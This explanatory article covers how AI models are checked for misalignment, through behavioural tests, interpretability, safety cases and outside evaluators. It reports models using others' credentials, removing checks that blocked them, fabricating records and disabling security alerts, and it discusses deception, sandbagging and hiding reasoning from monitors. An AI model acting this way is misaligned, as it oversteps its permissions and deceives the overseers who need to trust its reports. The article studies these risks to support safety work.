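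Fixed tests are also only one kind of behavioural evidence. OpenAI combines them with records of how models behave in training and real use, and gives AI agents a large computing budget to search for ways to make a model misbehave. According to Infobae, these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. In an earlier case inside the company, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts. A fixed test would probably not have covered that misunderstanding, because somebody would have had to anticipate it.

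### Is inspection any more reliable?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for looking inside models partly because developers can otherwise find ways to trick a model only by trying them. If they could see inside, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Others argue that looking inside would also help detect deception, because a clever enough system could say whatever its examiners want to hear, but faking the processes that produce its words would be much harder.

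Neel Nanda, who had worked out how a small neural network does modular addition, once accepted this argument. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he rejects it because it holds behavioural methods to a standard that inspection doesn't meet either. Researchers' tools give only an imperfect picture of a model, so it is especially hard to prove that something is absent. If researchers find no sign of deception in the part of a model they understand, there may still be deception in the rest. One commenter said he knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

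Nanda also thinks that examiners could do much more with behavioural tests. They could put the same question to many copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers, set traps that invite the model to reveal its intentions, or edit its chain of thought so that it seems to have concluded that it is not being tested. But he doubts that any method, or all of them together, will be highly reliable against a system much more intelligent than people. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe.

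Another commenter gave a good reason for still preferring to examine internals in some cases. Companies work hard to make a model's replies sound friendly and well-meaning, so the replies are the part of its behaviour most likely to sound good whatever its aims are. Its internals may have been shaped less by this effort. This advantage could shrink if developers also began training models to make their internals look harmless.

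Nanda concludes that researchers should use both behavioural tests and inspection, because their errors may differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of misaligned models and inspection misses 50 per cent. If the errors are independent, only 10 per cent of misaligned models get past both. If inspection misses every model that the tests miss, 20 per cent still get past both. The weaker method can therefore be worth using, as long as it catches some of the models that the other misses. Even 10 per cent is a hundred times what Nanda's standard allows.

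### From evidence to a safety case

Engineers in other dangerous industries set out such mixed evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should also have to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. The developer then has the burden of proof, and a clean test record becomes one premise of an argument that others can examine.

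Proposals combine the premises differently. In its Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from behavioural tests, and Business Standard reports that the company plans to pursue several lines of argument in parallel so that its case doesn't depend on any one. OpenAI is having outsiders check its case. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Goodfire, which will analyse models' internals. Depending on what they are assessing, the organisations can see source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess, which rest on different kinds of evidence.

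| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the models no incentive to subvert oversight | Provenance | An incentive that nobody noticed |
| Strong tests don't bring out subversion | Behaviour in tests | Evaluation awareness |
| The models haven't attempted subversion in use inside the company | Behaviour in use | Attempts that the monitoring missed |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Chain of thought and monitoring records | Reasoning that the models don't write down |

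The four claims support one another to some extent. Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for the claim about use than for the claim about tests, since models in use are doing real work. But the claim about use depends on monitors noticing what happens, and both claims would be harder to defend if models stopped writing down their reasoning. The four are therefore less independent than they look. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* finds a similar weakness in Anthropic's evidence. The models that judged Opus 4.8's behaviour came largely from its own family, so they may have agreed with one another because they shared the same assumptions.

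The outsiders' access is also limited. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised evaluators the same access as employees, and thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of this. Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

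A safety case concerns a particular context, so a developer who can't show that a system has good aims may still be able to argue that it could do little harm where it is deployed. One commenter on Nanda's essay points out that research on controlling AI systems usually takes this approach and relies mostly on claims that a system can't do certain things. For instance, a bank could let a system draft payments but require a member of staff to approve each one. If the argument is that the system lacks the skill to get round this barrier, it relies on failure in tests as evidence of inability, and sandbagging could mislead the bank. Training the system further on correct examples before relying on its failure would be a sensible precaution. If the argument is instead that the system has no access to the accounts, the bank can check that without knowing anything about the system's aims or internals.
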